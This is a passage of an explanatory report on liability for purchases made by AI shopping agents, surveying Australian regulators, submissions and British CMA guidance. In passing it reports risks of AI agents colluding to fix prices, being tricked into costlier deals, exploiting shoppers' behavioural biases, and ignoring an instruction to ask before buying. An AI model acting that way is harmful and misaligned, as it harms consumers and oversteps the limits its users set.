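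The ACCC and ASIC have mostly warned about risks, and none of the warnings below settles who pays for a mistaken purchase. According to PPC Land, the ACCC's December 2025 report on AI noted that agents raise questions of liability when they cause harm. *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers* (2026), an interview with the ACCC's chair, also mentions the risk that someone could trick shoppers' agents into more expensive deals. AAP's *Watchdog pushes financial literacy to counter AI boom* reports that ASIC warned agentic AI could exploit people's behavioural biases and make scams worse.

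The Reserve Bank of Australia, which regulates payment systems, has come closest to addressing who bears the loss. In its *Review of Payments System Regulation*, an issues paper published in June 2026, the bank expects new types of fraud, as well as disputes over whether a shopper meant to pay and whether the purchase met their expectations. It links these disputes to agents that make more decisions themselves, and says that in current trials the shopper confirms the purchase. The bank asked whether it should regulate, and plans to publish its priorities by the end of 2026 and consult further by mid-2027.

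The most specific proposal came from the small business ombudsman, who wants whoever has "meaningful control" over the agent's decisions to be liable. The ombudsman says this includes the ability to influence the steps and safeguards an AI system uses. Under this rule, the developer would probably pay if its agent ignored an instruction to ask first. Other cases would be less clear because several parties can share control. The developer designs the agent, the card network may restrict its token, and the shopper may have turned off confirmations.

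Consumer groups have said less about AI agents that make purchases. The Justice and Equity Centre co-signed a joint response to Treasury's review. The response gave examples of harm from AI in several industries and recommended changes to consumer law (*Submission to Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*). But none of the 56 published submissions to the Reserve Bank came from a consumer advocacy group, while several came from companies that would handle these payments, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and the four largest banks. The Reserve Bank also received 25 confidential submissions, some of which may have come from consumer groups.

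### Whether the existing rules are enough

The industry argues that Australia can rely on existing rules because good records of consent will prevent most disputes. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, says Mastercard's system offers "full transparency at every step". Treasury's findings also lend this argument some support. *Fitness for purpose in a different sense*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, reports that Treasury's review found no need for a separate AI chapter in the consumer law.

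This argument is strong when the shopper confirms the purchase. Someone who presses Google's Buy button or approves an order in Muse has seen the order and agreed to it, much as on an ordinary website. The existing rules would work about as well as they do for other online shopping.

Better records are less useful to shoppers who give an agent standing permission to buy. A precise record of instructions can help a shopper show that the agent broke them, but a record of a broad permission helps the bank show that the shopper authorised a purchase they didn't want. Better records also don't determine whether the shop, the bank or the developer should pay for an agent's mistake. Treasury's review doesn't answer that either, because it covered the consumer law, while much of this dispute concerns payments.

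Britain has more specific guidance for businesses, but it leaves the same gap. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), covers businesses that use agents for tasks such as recommending products and processing refunds. According to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), consumer law applies to an agent's conduct as it would to a person's, and businesses can face fines. The guidance is not legally binding, but the CMA expects businesses to be open about using AI, test and monitor their agents, and fix problems promptly.

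The British regulator would therefore be unlikely to excuse a shop that blamed its agent for wrongly refusing to refund faulty shoes. The guidance is less useful to a shopper whose own agent ordered the wrong size. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, Britain has no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent is involved in starting a payment, including when it orders too much or misunderstands the shopper.
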